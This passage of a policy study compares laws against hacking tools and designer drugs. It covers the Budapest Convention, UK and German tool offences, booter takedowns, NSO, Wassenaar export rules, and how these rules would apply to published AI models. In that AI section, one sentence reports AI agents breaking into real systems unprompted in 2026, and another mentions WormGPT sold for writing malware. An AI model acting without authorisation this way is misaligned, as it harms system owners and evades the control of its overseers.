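Malware spreads even more easily than a gun design, because a copied program works as soon as somebody runs it. Since about 2000, governments have tried to control it through criminal law, which covers people who break into computers or supply programs for doing so, and through export controls, which cover companies that sell such programs abroad. Both must allow for honest security testers, who use the same programs as criminals. General AI models would raise the same problem on a larger scale, since almost everything they do has a lawful use.

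### Intrusion offences and tool offences

Section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to gain access to a computer without permission, whatever program the intruder uses. Penetration testers do much the same things but commit no crime, because they have permission from the company that pays them to try to break into its systems and report the weak points.

Police can usually enforce an intrusion offence only after the damage is done, and the intruder may live in another country. The offence also poorly covers someone who writes a program and sells it to a hundred intruders without touching a victim's computer. Prosecutors could charge the seller with assisting, but they would have to link the sale to a crime. Many countries have therefore made it an offence to make, sell or obtain intrusion tools. In the formula for expected harm, this tool offence is meant to reduce the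 number of people with the means to attack, while an intrusion offence mainly discourages people who already have the means.

Offences covering hacking tools are harder to draft. Nmap, a free program that maps a computer network, is useful both to the people who maintain the network and to anyone planning to attack it. If legislators banned every program that could help an intruder, they would also ban most of the tools that security testers use.

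### Three tests for a criminal tool

The main treaty is the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, which 30 countries signed in Budapest in November 2001. About 80 have now joined, though Russia and China have not. Article 6 requires members to punish anyone who intentionally makes, sells, obtains for use or distributes a program "designed or adapted primarily for the purpose of committing" a computer crime, and who intends it to be used for one. It exempts authorised testing and the protection of computer systems.

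The word "primarily" was a compromise, according to the treaty's explanatory report. The drafters considered covering only programs made exclusively for crime, but feared that prosecutors could almost never prove that a program had no other purpose. They also rejected covering every program and relying on the defendant's intent alone. A country can opt out of most of Article 6 as long as it punishes the sale and distribution of stolen passwords and other access codes.

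The UK's test depends almost entirely on what the defendant intends or believes. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act covers any "article", including any program or data in electronic form. The section makes it a crime to make or supply an article intending it to be used in a computer misuse offence, or to obtain one for that purpose. It is also a crime to supply one "believing that it is likely to be used" in such an offence, even if the supplier does not want it to be. The maximum sentence is two years.

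The "likely" test worried people who publish security tools, since they know that some of their users are criminals. Guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales partly addresses this worry by telling them to consider whether the program was made solely for crime, whether it is sold through ordinary commercial channels, and whether many people use it lawfully. So the program's design matters in practice, although the statute does not mention it.

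Germany's section 202c, in force since August 2007, applies to programs "whose purpose" is to commit certain computer crimes. Three people asked Germany's Federal Constitutional Court to strike it down. One ran a penetration-testing company and sometimes obtained real malware from dubious internet forums for its tests. Another was a Berlin professor who gave his students tools such as Nmap and knew that a few had misused them. The third simply used Linux with Nmap installed.

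The court refused to hear the complaints because none of the three complainants was breaking the law. It held in BVerfG (2009) that a program can be suitable for crime without that being its purpose. The law covers a program only if somebody developed or modified it with the intention of committing these crimes, and that intention must show outwardly, for instance in the program itself or in advertising clearly aimed at illegal use. The law therefore did not cover the professor's tools. It probably did cover the testing company's malware, but the company had its clients' permission to use it and so was not preparing a crime.

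The table compares how the three provisions treat people who may have identical software.

| | Budapest Convention, Article 6 | UK, section 3A | Germany, section 202c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs covered | Those designed or adapted mainly for computer crime | Any program or data | Those whose developer visibly intended computer crime |
| Required state of mind | Intent that somebody use it for a crime | Intent or, for suppliers, belief that criminal use is likely | Expecting criminal use and accepting it |
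| Tester who obtains malware for an authorised test | Exempt | No offence | No offence |
| Person who publishes a lawful tool, knowing a few people will misuse it | Usually outside | Depends on the meaning of "likely" | Outside |

There is little evidence that these offences made tools scarcer. When section 202c passed, some German developers took their programs offline or moved them to foreign websites. An opinion piece in the technology news site The Register (2009) argued that the law had not reduced the spread of hacking tools in Germany or anywhere else, and had left security professionals unsure what was legal. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, told the constitutional court that criminals could still get malware from foreign sources. Neither critic offered figures, but a national ban cannot easily reach files hosted abroad, as New Jersey found with gun designs.

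### Police action against paid attack services

The evidence is much better on the sale of denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or home internet connection with so much traffic that it stops working. Sites known as booters sell these attacks for a few dollars a month. Their operators call them tools for testing one's own servers, but running a booter is illegal in most countries. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) mentions teenagers who use booters to disrupt online exams at school. When PayPal closed booters' accounts, the sellers lost a good deal of revenue and switched to cryptocurrency.

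*Booting the Booters*, a 2019 paper by Collier, Thomas and colleagues, measured how police action affected the number of attacks. It used five years of records from decoy machines that attackers had tried to use for sending traffic to their victims, along with the running totals of attacks that booters display on their own websites. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how many attacks to expect each week, given the long-term trend and the time of year, and then looked for departures from that estimate after each police action.

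Highly publicised court cases had no consistent effect. Taking down a single booter led to a brief fall in attacks. HackForums, a large hacking forum, closed the section where booters advertised, which reduced attacks worldwide for 13 weeks. In December 2018, the FBI arrested three booter operators and seized 15 web addresses, and attacks fell by a third for at least 10 weeks. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), another study of the FBI operation, used traffic data from two internet providers and a major exchange point where networks connect. It also found only a temporary reduction, and one booter soon returned at a new address.

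A larger campaign began on 14 December 2022, when the FBI and its partners seized the addresses of 48 of the largest booters, about half of those then operating. They seized 13 more addresses in May 2023. Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) set up fake booters that warned people who registered. Vu and colleagues, some of whom had helped the police choose the targets, compared four sets of attack data from before and after the first seizures.

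| Source of data | Weekly attacks before | Weekly attacks after | Fall | Fall after allowing for trend and season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch (decoy machines) | 45,000 | 25,000 | 44% | 39% |
| AmpPot (decoy machines) | 80,000 | 40,000 | 50% | 43% |
| Netscout (a security company), attacks of the kind booters favour | 100,000 | 70,000 | 30% | 16% |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million | 45 million | 18% | 13% |

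The last column converts the paper's regression coefficients into percentages. These estimates are imprecise. For example, the range for Hopscotch is 3% to 62%. Attacks also often decline around Christmas. Two of the four datasets showed a significant fall in December 2021, when there was no comparable takedown, so Vu and colleagues regard the measured effect as an upper bound.

Attacks recovered within about six weeks, and in the Hopscotch data they then rose above their earlier level. The seizures of May 2023 had no clear effect on the number of attacks. Vu and colleagues say that recovery also took about six weeks after the 2018 operation, less than the ten weeks Collier and colleagues had found.

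If attacks fall by 30% for six weeks, the total for the year falls by about 3.5%. To keep attacks 30% lower all year, police would need eight or nine operations as effective as the December one.

The seizures did more damage to the booters they targeted. *Taking Down Booters*, the team's summary on the Cambridge security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, reports that more than half of the December booters came back, typically within about 20 hours, but their new sites drew 80–90% fewer visits than the old ones. Another 23 never returned, and one operator wrote on Telegram that his illegal income had become too risky. The two biggest booters, which had escaped both rounds of seizures, grew no faster than before. Small new services accounted for most of the recovery, so demand seems to have shifted to sellers the police had not yet found.

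Booter customers seem easy to deter. Hardly any visitors to the seized sites hid their identity with a VPN or by other means, and many customers wrongly believe buying an attack is legal. From December 2017 to June 2018, the NCA bought Google advertisements warning people in Britain who searched for booters. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds and stopped the growth in attacks on British targets for about six months, while attacks on other countries kept rising. The effect faded soon after the advertisements stopped.

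European police have since come to use such advertisements routinely. In April 2026, they and their partners seized another 53 booter addresses and arrested four people in *Operation PowerOFF* (Paganini, 2026). CyberScoop reports that seized databases contained more than three million user accounts and that police sent over 75,000 warnings. The operation has now entered what Europol calls a "prevention phase", which includes warning messages on the blockchains that customers use to pay (The Brussels Times, *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust*, 2026).

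Warnings are unlikely to stop the most capable attackers. Akamai, which sells protection against such attacks, describes two networks of one to four million hijacked household devices that became a dominant threat in 2025 and 2026, until the US Justice Department and its partners disrupted them. Vu and colleagues do not expect police to end the trade, but they would count it as a success if attacks became the work of skilled individuals instead of something any teenager can buy.

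### Pirated copies of Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike is a commercial program that imitates an intruder already inside a company's network, so the company can practise its response. Its owner, Fortra, checks customers before selling it. Criminals use pirated copies, including in ransomware attacks, in which they lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment.

In 2023, Fortra, Microsoft and an organisation that shares security information among hospitals asked a US federal court for permission to cut off servers running pirated copies of Cobalt Strike, Fortra's security-testing tool. They relied partly on copyright law, which suited the case because a copyright owner does not have to prove what the user intended. Any unlicensed copy breaks the law, and testers with a licence are not at risk.

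Police then joined in with an operation led by the NCA. In one week in June 2024, it reported 690 internet addresses in 27 countries to the companies hosting them, and 593 were offline by the end of the week. Fortra said in March 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies it saw in use had fallen by 80% in two years. That is the company's own count, and it measures copies of one product, not attacks. Criminals can use other tools, some of them free and open-source. The copyright method would not work against those, because anyone may copy them.

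### Ransomware after the police actions of 2024

Ransomware groups often have a core team that writes the software and runs a website, and partners, known as affiliates, who carry out the attacks for a share of the ransom. In December 2023, the FBI seized websites belonging to ALPHV, also known as BlackCat. In February 2024, police from ten countries took over the systems of LockBit, then the most active group, and in May they named the man they believed was its leader.

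Vu and colleagues note that LockBit was back online within a week. However, it did not regain its position. The NCA counted 69 active affiliates in May, down from 194 before the operation. BlackCat collapsed in March after it kept a $22 million ransom from the American company Change Healthcare instead of sharing it with the affiliate who carried out the attack.

Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, first estimated that ransom payments fell 35% in 2024, from $1.25 billion to $814 million. The drop came in the second half of the year. Its estimates tend to rise as it identifies more of the criminals' accounts, and it has since raised the 2024 total to $892 million, which reduces the fall to about 29% if the 2023 figure still holds. Its first estimate for 2025 is $820 million.

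The number of victims the groups claimed on their websites rose by about half in 2025, while total payments stayed roughly flat. This suggests that attacks became more common and a smaller share of victims paid. The police probably contributed to the lower share by making the groups look unreliable, since a victim has less reason to pay a gang that may vanish or break its promise to delete the stolen data. But companies have also improved their backups, and no study has separated the two effects. Payment totals also leave out most of the damage, such as weeks of closed hospitals and factories.

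### The Wassenaar entry on intrusion software

Some registered companies make intrusion software and sell it to police forces and intelligence agencies. In 2012, the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab reported that FinFisher, made by the British-German Gamma Group, had been used against Bahraini activists. Campaigners called on governments to require a licence to export such software.

The natural place to do this was the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which about 40 states agree on lists of weapons and of goods with both civilian and military uses. Each member then writes the lists into its own export law. Britain proposed an entry on intrusion software, and the members adopted it in December 2013. It defines intrusion software as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, or to defeat a device's protections, that does at least one of two things:

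- it extracts data, or modifies system or user data
- it changes the normal execution path of a program so that the program carries out instructions from outside

The entry requires a licence for the equipment and programs used to create, deliver or operate intrusion software, but not for intrusion software itself. If the software itself needed a licence, someone who took an infected phone across a border could be an illegal exporter. The entry also covers the "technology" (in export law, technical information) for developing intrusion software. This part caused most of the trouble, because security researchers also exchange information about how to get past a device's protections when they want somebody to fix a weakness.

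### The US proposal of 2015 and the rule of 2021

In May 2015, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring a licence to export these items to every country except Canada. It would normally have refused licences for products that used "zero-day" flaws, which are unknown to the software's maker.

Researchers and technology companies objected that the rule would mostly hinder defence. An American who found a flaw in a foreign company's product might need a licence to explain it to that company. US export law also treats giving controlled information to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, so colleagues in the same office might need a licence to share it. Companies responding to an attack often have to share samples across borders within hours, but a licence can take weeks. Google said it would need thousands, possibly tens of thousands, of licences. Hewlett-Packard withdrew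 from a hacking contest in Japan that autumn because of the Wassenaar rules.

The Commerce Department received more than 260 comments and did not adopt the proposal. The United States reopened talks with the other Wassenaar members, with security researchers on its delegation, and in 2017 they agreed to exempt information shared to report a flaw or respond to an attack. They also narrowed the entry on programs to cover only those that command and control intrusion software.

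The department published its final approach in October 2021, and it took effect in March 2022. The rule requires licences for the listed items but creates a broad exception, called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which depends on who will receive them:

| Recipient | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| Private buyers in most countries, and allied governments | No |
| Government agencies in countries the US considers a security or weapons concern, including China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates | Yes, with narrow exceptions |
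| Private buyers in China, Russia and some other countries | Yes, except for reporting flaws, responding to attacks and certain trusted firms |
| Anyone in Iran, North Korea or Cuba | Yes |
| Anyone, if the exporter knows or has reason to know that they will use it on a system without the owner's permission | Yes |

The rule in the last row brings the criminal-law test of knowledge into export control. US export rules also generally exclude software and information available to anyone without restriction. A researcher can therefore post an intrusion tool on a public website for download in any country, while a company selling a similar tool privately to a foreign police force may need a licence.

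### NSO Group

The best-known seller of intrusion software is NSO Group, an Israeli company whose product Pegasus can take over a phone without its owner noticing. NSO says it sells only to governments, under licences from Israel's defence ministry. Israel is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement. Journalists and researchers have found Pegasus on the phones of reporters, activists and politicians in many countries.

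In November 2021, the US Commerce Department put NSO on its Entity List, saying that it had supplied spyware to foreign governments that used it against officials, journalists and activists. American companies then needed a licence to sell NSO anything covered by US export rules, and the department would normally refuse. The listing frightened investors, although it did not freeze NSO's money or forbid other governments to buy its Pegasus spyware. Within weeks, the credit-rating agency Moody's warned that NSO might default on about $500 million of debt. Israel reportedly cut the number of countries to which its companies could sell such products from 102 to 37. In 2022, the American defence contractor L3Harris dropped talks about buying NSO's technology after the White House objected. A group of American investors bought control of the company in 2025 for tens of millions of dollars. Investors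 had valued it at $1 billion in 2019.

NSO also lost a lawsuit that WhatsApp filed in 2019, accusing it of using the messaging service to break into about 1,400 phones. NSO argued that its government customers operated Pegasus, but WhatsApp presented evidence that customers only had to enter a phone number and NSO's system did the rest. In December 2024, a federal judge in California, Phyllis Hamilton, found NSO liable for computer hacking and for breaking WhatsApp's terms of service. In May 2025, a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 for its losses and about $167 million in punitive damages.

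Hamilton cut the punitive damages to about $4 million in October 2025, nine times the compensation. She reasoned that courts had not yet decided enough smartphone surveillance cases for her to call NSO's behaviour exceptionally bad. But she also banned NSO from targeting WhatsApp again. The ban may matter more than the money, because much of NSO's business depends on reaching phones through popular apps, and the company had told her that an injunction could force it to close. NSO appealed.

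### The Pall Mall Process

The UK and France launched the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to bring governments, companies and campaigners together to address the trade in commercial hacking tools. British officials had estimated that at least 80 countries had bought such tools in the previous decade. In April 2025, more than 20 states endorsed a code of practice in Paris, agreeing to license exports of these tools, supervise their own agencies' use of them, and avoid buying from irresponsible sellers.

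The code is voluntary, and Israel was not among the states that first endorsed it. It is most likely to have an effect through government purchasing, since governments are the main customers for spyware. But the endorsing states have not agreed to stop buying it, and some clearly want it. In January 2025, WhatsApp accused another spyware company, Paragon, of targeting about 90 of its users. Later that year, the US immigration enforcement agency revived a $2 million contract with Paragon.

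### Companies and criminals

Export controls have constrained companies that sell hacking tools to governments much more than they have constrained criminals. NSO had lenders, American suppliers, and a home government that could refuse it licences. FinFisher's German companies filed for insolvency in 2022 during a criminal investigation, and the next year Munich prosecutors charged four former managers with selling to Turkey without an export licence. Ransomware groups do not apply for export licences, and their affiliates may live in countries that rarely extradite anyone.

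Even among companies, it is unclear whether the controls have reduced the total amount of spying or only NSO's share of it. A government that cannot buy Pegasus can approach one of NSO's competitors, and spyware firms often change their names, owners and home countries. Nobody has a count of spyware attacks comparable to the data on booters.

Police seizures, fake DDoS-for-hire sites and the exposure of ransomware leaders put more pressure on criminals, because their businesses depend on websites and customers' trust. Most of the measured effects lasted weeks, though LockBit's decline lasted much longer.

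### Applying these rules to a general AI model

Suppose the five developers from the rented office publish their model's weights. The model can write letters and teach mathematics, and it can find security flaws, which helps both people who repair software and people who attack it. Under the German test, it is not a criminal tool, because its developers did not intend it for crime. Someone who adapted it for break-ins and advertised it to criminals could be guilty. The seller of WormGPT, a chatbot that appeared on hacking forums in 2023, promoted it for writing malware and fraudulent emails, which is close to the advertising the German court had in mind.

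The British test is harder to apply. If a million people download the model and one in 10,000 uses it for a computer crime, there will be 100 offenders. The developers could hardly deny that they expected some, but whether they supplied an article they believed "likely" to be used in an offence depends on whether a court considers all the copies together or a typical one. If it considers them together, publishing almost any useful model is a crime, and so is publishing Nmap. If it considers a typical copy, the developers are not liable even if the 100 offenders do enormous damage. A test of what people intend or believe is also of little use for AI agents such as those that broke into real systems in 2026 without anybody asking them to.

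Exceptions for security testers would work fairly well for AI models, because the exceptions depend on the computer owner's permission. A hospital can let a tester use an AI model against its network just as it can let one use Cobalt Strike.

Police could also treat a website that sells AI-assisted attacks as they treat booters. Its less skilled customers may be easy to scare, and seizing it would probably give victims a few weeks' relief. But seizing a booter disrupts its customers because they have to find another seller, and someone with a copy of the model at home doesn't need one. Fake sites wouldn't deter that person either, since the fake booters worked by making buyers distrust sellers.

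Publishing the model would put it outside export controls, as it does a hacking tool. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most advanced AI models. The rule exempted openly published weights and covered only models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, so either limit would have excluded a published, cheaply trained model. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

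Spyware also goes out of date in a way that a general model might not. Apple, Google and WhatsApp keep repairing the flaws that Pegasus relies on, so NSO's customers depend on the company to find new ones. A court order against NSO or a lack of money can therefore make Pegasus less effective even for governments that already have it. A general model that could find new flaws by itself would remain useful after its developers went bankrupt or were imprisoned.

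## Designer drugs: laws that ban by effect

Laws against hacking tools depend heavily on what the maker or seller intended, while drug laws have traditionally relied on a statutory list of banned substances. A laboratory identifies what the police have seized, and the court checks whether it is on the list. But a chemist can change a few atoms in a banned molecule and get a drug with much the same effect, which dealers can sell until the government adds it to the list.

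The results are known as designer drugs, "legal highs" or, in official documents, new psychoactive substances. From the mid-2000s, websites and "head shops", which sell pipes and other drug accessories, offered them openly, often labelled as plant food or incense. The EU's drugs agency, EUDA (2026), now monitors 1,050 of them. At the end of 2019 it monitored about 790, already more than twice the number of substances that the UN drug conventions controlled, according to Varì, Mannocchi and colleagues (2020), in *New Psychoactive Substances*.

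Governments have tried four ways to avoid banning each new molecule separately. Suppose a chemist alters a banned stimulant and a shop sells the result in packets marked "not for human consumption". The table shows what would decide the shopkeeper's case under each approach.

| Approach | Examples | What decides the case | Shopkeeper's best defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to a listed drug | US, 1986 | Whether the structure and effect are "substantially similar" to a listed drug's, and what the seller knew | Chemists disagree about the similarity |
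| Chemical families | Germany, 2016; US (2018) and China (2019) for drugs like fentanyl | Whether the molecule fits a written chemical description | The alteration falls outside the description |
| Approval before sale | New Zealand, 2013 | Whether the regulator has approved the product | An approval, if there is one |
| Any psychoactive effect | Ireland, 2010; UK, 2016 | Whether the substance can alter the mind of somebody who takes it | The substance has no such effect, or is exempt |

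### Similarity to a listed drug

The US Analogue Act of 1986 treats some unlisted substances as if they were in Schedule I, the most restricted class of drugs. The substance must be intended for human consumption, and its chemical structure must be "substantially similar" to that of a Schedule I or II drug. Most courts also require that it has a similar or stronger effect on the central nervous system, or that the seller claimed or intended that it would.

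Chemistry has no agreed measure of substantial similarity. In 1992, a federal judge in Colorado dismissed charges over a drug called AET because experts could not agree whether its structure resembled that of a listed drug. He held that the Act was too vague to apply to it. Prosecutors must also prove similarity again in each trial, since one jury's finding about a substance doesn't bind the next.

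In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled on what a seller must know to be convicted. Stephen McFadden had supplied "bath salts", powders with stimulant effects, to a video shop in Virginia, in packets labelled as unfit for human consumption. The trial judge told the jury that it was enough if McFadden meant people to consume them. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors must also show either that the defendant knew the law controlled the substance, even if he did not know what it was, or that he knew the features that make it an analogue, even if he had never heard of the Act.

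The ruling protects someone who honestly believes he is selling incense. It also helps a shopkeeper who avoids asking what is in the packets, although the Court said juries can infer knowledge from behaviour such as hiding stock. The chemist who designed the molecule is easier to convict, because he chose its structure to resemble a banned drug, but he may live in another country.

### Chemical families

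Legislators can avoid arguments over whether a new drug is similar to a banned one by banning a core structure and specified alterations to it. Fentanyl is a powerful opioid that hospitals use as a painkiller, and dealers once sold many variants of it. In February 2018, the US Drug Enforcement Administration temporarily banned every unlisted drug that a chemist could make by altering fentanyl in one or more of five places. Congress made the ban permanent in July 2025. China, then a major source of these drugs, began controlling the whole family in May 2019.

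Under such a rule, a prosecutor doesn't have to prove that a substance has any effect, so the ban can also cover harmless molecules and possible medicines. According to Varì and colleagues, this is why the Netherlands decided in 2012 not to control drugs by group.

After China's ban, direct shipments of finished fentanyl to the United States fell sharply, and Mexican groups made the drug from Chinese ingredients. American deaths involving synthetic opioids rose from about 36,000 in 2019 to about 70,000 in 2021. The rise shows how little the family rule could achieve while dealers had an ample supply of fentanyl itself. It does not show that the rule failed, because the rule was aimed at variants and fentanyl had been a controlled drug for decades.

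Chemists can also move to a different family of drugs. Nitazenes are opioids that a Swiss company developed in the 1950s and never sold as medicines. Many are at least as strong as fentanyl, but their structure is different, so the fentanyl rules do not cover them.

Germany relied partly on medicines law to control designer drugs until July 2014, when the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a substance with no beneficial effect on health is not a medicine. In November 2016, Germany banned trade in whole families of drugs, including synthetic cannabinoids, which imitate cannabis. Dealers can go to prison, but people who buy for their own use face no penalty.

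Kühnl, Aydin and colleagues (2022), in *Taking the cat-and-mouse game to the next level*, interviewed 113 users, 33 staff of addiction services and 47 police officers, customs officers and prosecutors about the change in German law. People in all three groups had noticed new drugs designed to avoid the law. The best known was the cannabinoid Cumyl-PeGaClone. A prosecutor said about 27% of the products in one large trial contained it at a time when no German drug law covered it.

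Legislators widened the legal description of cannabinoids in July 2019 to cover such drugs. In August, police seized Cumyl-CBMICA, which has a four-atom ring where the law covered only rings of five to seven atoms. An amendment in July 2020 closed that gap, but the same month the researchers bought a product containing another variant that the law didn't cover. Legislators amended the law again in July 2021, and new substances appeared shortly afterwards.

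Most of the people interviewed expected little from the law. Many thought that use had fallen, but they mostly credited the drugs' worsening reputation. In national surveys, however, 0.9% of adults reported use in the previous year in both 2015 and 2018. Seizures suggest that the law did make legal alternatives scarcer. Some products also began to contain drugs already banned under the older and stricter narcotics law, perhaps because sellers who would be breaking the law anyway had less reason to avoid them.

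### Approval before sale

New Zealand reversed the burden of proof with its Psychoactive Substances Act of July 2013, which allowed a company to sell a recreational drug only if it had shown the regulator that the product posed no more than a low risk of harm. While officials wrote the detailed rules, they temporarily approved a few dozen products already on the market and restricted sales to licensed shops. The number of outlets fell from several thousand to about 150.

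The remaining shops drew queues, complaints from neighbours and protest marches. In May 2014, Parliament withdrew every temporary approval. It also barred the regulator from accepting animal tests as evidence that a product was safe, though officials could still use them as evidence that it was dangerous. Companies had no accepted way to prove low risk without animal tests, and a decade later the regulator had not approved any products.

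The Act has therefore worked as a total ban. Drugs that shops had sold under licence moved to street dealers, and New Zealand's coroners provisionally linked 40 to 45 deaths to synthetic cannabinoids in the year to June 2018. It was reasonable to make sellers pay to find out whether their products were safe, but the Act failed because Parliament left companies with a test that none of them could pass.

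### Any psychoactive effect

Ireland was the first European country to ban substances based on their effect on the mind. In May 2010, it added about 200 substances to its list of controlled drugs, and in August a new Act made it a crime to sell any other psychoactive substance. A substance counts as psychoactive under the Act if it can significantly change, for instance, mood, thinking or behaviour, or if it can cause dependence.

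The UK's Psychoactive Substances Act, in force since 26 May 2016, has a wider definition and does not require the change to be significant. A substance is psychoactive if it can affect a person's "mental functioning or emotional state" by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. Taken literally, the definition covers coffee and wine, and critics said it could include flowers, perfume and church incense.

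The Act therefore exempts alcohol, nicotine, tobacco, caffeine, food and medicines. It also exempts drugs already controlled under the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971, the UK's traditional list, because that law has its own penalties. Health care and research are exempt too. A seller commits an offence only if they know that somebody is likely to take the substance for its psychoactive effect, or are reckless about whether somebody is, so a florist is safe even if the scent of roses lifts a customer's mood.

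Making, selling or importing a psychoactive substance carries up to seven years in prison. Possessing one for personal use is legal except in prisons and other places of detention.

The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) explains how prosecutors prove that a substance is psychoactive. A forensic laboratory first matches the seized sample to a reference sample of a known compound. If government scientists have already tested that compound, they supply a report and an expert statement. The tests use cells in a laboratory, rather than volunteers, to check whether the compound acts on the same brain receptors as known drugs. If the compound is new, the police must decide whether the case justifies commissioning a test.

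Defendants have challenged the definition mainly over nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, which caterers use to whip cream and hospitals use as a painkiller. In 2017, the Court of Appeal in London rejected the argument that the gas was exempt as a medicine, because the canisters had not been made for medical use and the sellers were supplying them for recreational use.

In *R v Rochester* (2018), the defence argued that laughing gas affects the central nervous system only indirectly. The Court of Appeal held that a substance has a psychoactive effect under the Act if it alters someone's mental state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system, whether directly or indirectly.

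This made prosecutions simpler but widened the law. In 2016, the government's scientific advisers had concluded that "poppers", inhaled liquids that widen the blood vessels, fell outside the Act because they affected the brain only indirectly. The *Rochester* ruling undermined that reasoning and left the legal status of poppers unclear. The government later moved nitrous oxide to the older list, and possessing it for recreational use has been a crime since November 2023.

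### Whether psychoactivity can be a legal test

The drug policy researchers Peter Reuter and Bryce Pardo criticised the British proposal in 2016. According to Kühnl and colleagues, they argued that psychoactivity is a confused concept, and that turning it into something a court can apply is extremely hard and perhaps impossible. They also thought it wrong to punish people for selling a substance without considering how harmful it is.

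The first objection is right about the definition on its own. Almost everything people eat, drink or smell can affect their mood a little, and the definition sets no minimum effect. It becomes usable only with the exemptions and the rule about the seller's knowledge, which together remove most of the absurd cases. Prosecutions mostly involve drugs that people buy to get high, and few concern roses or perfume.

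Courts have been able to apply the Act. By early 2018, prosecutors in Great Britain had brought 272 cases and won 183 convictions, and judges had accepted laboratory evidence that synthetic cannabinoids are psychoactive. The Home Office found no sign that the ban had hurt any exempt trade. But police recorded few offences, and took no further action on 42% of those in England and Wales, because prosecution was not in the public interest or the evidence was weak. In Scotland, where the law requires corroboration, prosecutions did not begin until May 2017. Ireland reportedly secured only a handful of convictions in the first five years of its ban. So Reuter and Pardo were too pessimistic about whether courts could use the test, though it does add cost and delay.

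The reply to their second objection is that the British Act is only the first stage. It bans the sale of a new drug immediately, and the government can move the drug to the older list, with longer sentences and a possession offence, once scientists have evidence of harm. The government moved the most common synthetic cannabinoids at the time in December 2016, seven months after the Act took effect. In 2017, the average prison sentence for possessing a substance with intent to supply it was 10 months under the new Act. For making or supplying listed drugs, it was between 15 and 45 months, depending on the drug's class. Punishment therefore depends partly on harm, but a judge can still imprison someone for selling a substance that nobody has shown to be harmful.

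### Shops, users and street dealers in Britain

The ban ended open sales quickly. Six months after it started, police had counted 332 shops that had stopped selling the drugs and another 31 that had closed. Many stopped before the Act took effect. In one area with 24 such shops, 14 had closed before police could deliver a warning letter.

Online sellers reacted similarly. The National Crime Agency knew of 104 British sites selling the drugs. When the Act took effect, 68 closed or removed the products, 17 said they had moved elsewhere in the EU and 19 stayed active. The agency suspended seven of the 19, and only three were still running in August 2017. Few of the sellers seem to have moved to the dark web, the hidden part of the internet, but Britain was one of the leading sources of these drugs there both before and after the ban.

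The Home Office then compared drug use before and after the Act, mainly with household surveys and treatment records:

| Measure | Before the Act | After the Act |
|---|---|---|
| People aged 16–24 who had used a new substance in the past year, England and Wales | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| People aged 16–59 who had done so | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Users who got their latest supply from a shop | 25% | 13% |
| Adults starting treatment in England who named a new substance | 2,042 | 1,450 |
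| Adults in treatment for new substances in English prisons and other secure settings | 3,609 | 4,816 |
| Scottish prisoners who had used one in prison | 11% | 18% |

The figures for shops are not strictly comparable, because the later survey question included laughing gas. The review also had no comparison group, since the ban applied to the whole country at once. Some of the decline began earlier, when local officials raided shops, and moving synthetic cannabinoids to the older list also affected the results.

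The fall in use among young adults is still probably due largely to the Act. Overall drug use did not fall at the same time, and the decline came almost entirely from people who also used other illegal drugs. Among them, use of the new substances fell from 7.7% to 4.2% in a year and to 3.5% a year later. They were already breaking drug laws, so they probably stopped because the drugs had become harder to find and more expensive, rather than out of respect for a new law. In Scotland, a drugs charity reported that the price of synthetic cannabinoids had risen from £7 to £12 a gram over three years, and that of stimulants from £10 to £30.

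Some users may have switched to other drugs. Drug workers reported clients going back to cannabis or heroin, and cocaine and ecstasy use rose a year later. The surveys could not show whether the ban contributed to this rise, because the new drugs had too few users for switching to visibly change the total for a drug like cocaine.

Prisoners and homeless people changed their habits less. Street dealers who already sold heroin and crack began selling synthetic cannabinoids too, and in Manchester these dealers appeared near the former shops almost immediately. They sold the drugs in plain bags, so buyers knew even less about what they were taking. Test purchases in Manchester found samples up to 700 times as strong as those the shops had sold, though synthetic cannabinoids were getting stronger in other countries too. The effect on homeless people varied. In a small survey in Exeter, the share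 taking the drugs regularly fell from 61% to 25% in the months after the ban. In another survey, drug workers in about half the areas covered saw no change among vulnerable users.

### Deaths and treatment

*Deaths from novel psychoactive substances in England, Wales and Northern Ireland* (Deen, Claridge and colleagues, 2021) counts deaths in the three years before and the three years after the ban. It uses voluntary reports from coroners, who investigate unexplained deaths, in 75 of 93 districts. Deaths in which toxicologists found a new substance rose from 91 to 202, while other drug deaths rose by 8%. The paper gives the increase from 91 to 202 as 222%, but 202 is 2.2 times 91, which is an increase of 122%.

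The people who died were different too. Before the ban, 5 of the 91 had been homeless, in a hostel or in prison, compared with 43 of the 202 afterwards. The number with no known history of drug abuse fell from 19 to 14. New stimulants, which had been popular with recreational users, were found in 36 deaths before the ban and 8 after it, while the number of deaths in which synthetic cannabinoids were found rose from 38 to 157.

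These figures do not show that the Act caused more deaths. Deen and colleagues counted only substances that the older drug law did not yet control on the day the Act took effect. Their "before" figure leaves out deaths in 2013 from a drug that was controlled in 2015, for example, which exaggerates the rise. One cannabinoid, 5F-MDMB-PINACA, was present in 4 deaths before the ban and 89 after it. It also poisoned people in Germany, so it might well have spread in Britain even without the Act. The study does show that a ban on sales did not protect the heaviest users from a strong new drug. The Home Office, which had observed a shorter period, had reported a fall in such deaths in England and Wales and a large rise in Scotland.

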